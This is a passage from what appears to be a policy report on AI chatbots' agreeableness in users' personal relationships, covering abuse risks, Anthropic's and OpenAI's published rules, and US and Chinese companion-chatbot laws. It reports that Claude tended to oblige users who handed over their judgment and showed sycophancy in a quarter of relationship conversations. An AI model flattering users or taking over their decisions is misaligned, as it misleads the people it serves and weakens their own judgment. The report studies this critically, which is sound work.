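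An assistant can respect users without doing whatever they ask. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study of conversations where people handed their judgment over to Claude, they did so voluntarily, and Claude tended to oblige instead of redirecting them. Reducing sycophancy alone would not fix this, because a frank chatbot can make people's decisions for them as easily as a flattering one. An assistant would leave more of the decision to Hannah if it asked for her reasons, gave its view once and then helped with whatever lawful message she chose, instead of just writing the break-up message on request.

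The most serious objection concerns abuse. Nearly every step above could harm the woman whose husband hits her. Asking for his side might add to her self-blame. Suggesting a mutual friend could put her in danger, and a shared chat would let him see what she has said. A model trained on imagined vetoes might count the husband among the people who must find a reply acceptable. Isley and colleagues left abuse out of their experiment, so its results can't show that tactful criticism is safe in such cases.

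An assistant should therefore look for signs of fear, threats or control before it asks about the other person's side, and drop the usual questions if it finds any. It could help her think about her safety and where to find support outside her husband's circle, such as from a domestic violence service. It will sometimes be wrong, since abused people may not describe what is happening as abuse and abusive people may describe themselves as victims. Asking whether she feels safe could matter a great deal in her case, and it does little harm in an ordinary quarrel.

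The last drawback is that people have more reason to hide things from a chatbot the more it resembles Martin. The best compromise is probably for the chatbot to respond to confessions with help and to challenge only decisions that affect somebody else or are hard to undo. Hannah's message meets both conditions. No study has measured how much less candid people would be with a more challenging chatbot, and a company would need to know that before making one the default.

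### What company rules and laws require

The leading companies' own rules address agreeableness. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, the model should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage reliance that isn't in the user's interest. Anthropic says the constitution also calls for guidance that is honest and preserves the user's autonomy, and that it has begun to monitor both. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, the assistant should likewise not flatter users or agree with them all the time, and should support their ties to other people.

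These rules cover pushback and, to some extent, human contact. They don't appear to require anything that would make users examine their own reasons before hearing the model's view. They are also voluntary commitments, not law, and models don't always follow them. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships, even though Claude was already supposed to avoid it.

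American law has concentrated on other dangers. California's 2025 companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York's 2025 law has similar requirements, including regular reminders that the companion is not human. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) compares Chinese and American rules and describes the American approach as leaving the relationship to the user's choice and intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. Neither state's law limits how readily a chatbot may take a user's side. The warning-label experiment suggests that the AI notices they require may also do little for users' judgment. Another New York bill, S9051B, would ban companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

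China's rules come closest to the subject of this report because they address both agreeableness and the replacement of real social interaction, while neither American law covers both. The Chinese rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency and damage their real relationships. They also must not design a service to replace real social interaction, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

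The scope of the ban on catering to users is less clear. Latham & Watkins joins the ban's parts with "and", which suggests that flattery breaks the rule only if it also causes dependency and harms relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins them with "or", which would make excessive catering an offence by itself. On the first reading, a regulator would have to show that a chatbot had damaged someone's relationships, which would be very hard to prove given the research so far.

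The rules also leave out question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A companion character that Hannah talked to every night would be covered, but a general assistant she used mainly for spreadsheets might not be, even if it gave her the same reply about Beth. The fines are small for a large company, starting at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for providers that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one, and reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if somebody's life or health suffers. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat.

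Providers in China must contact a user's guardian or emergency contact when they detect a threat to the user's life. OpenAI's version is optional, and users can change or remove their contact at any time. That choice matters for a woman whose husband hits her, because she may have named him as her emergency contact when she signed up.
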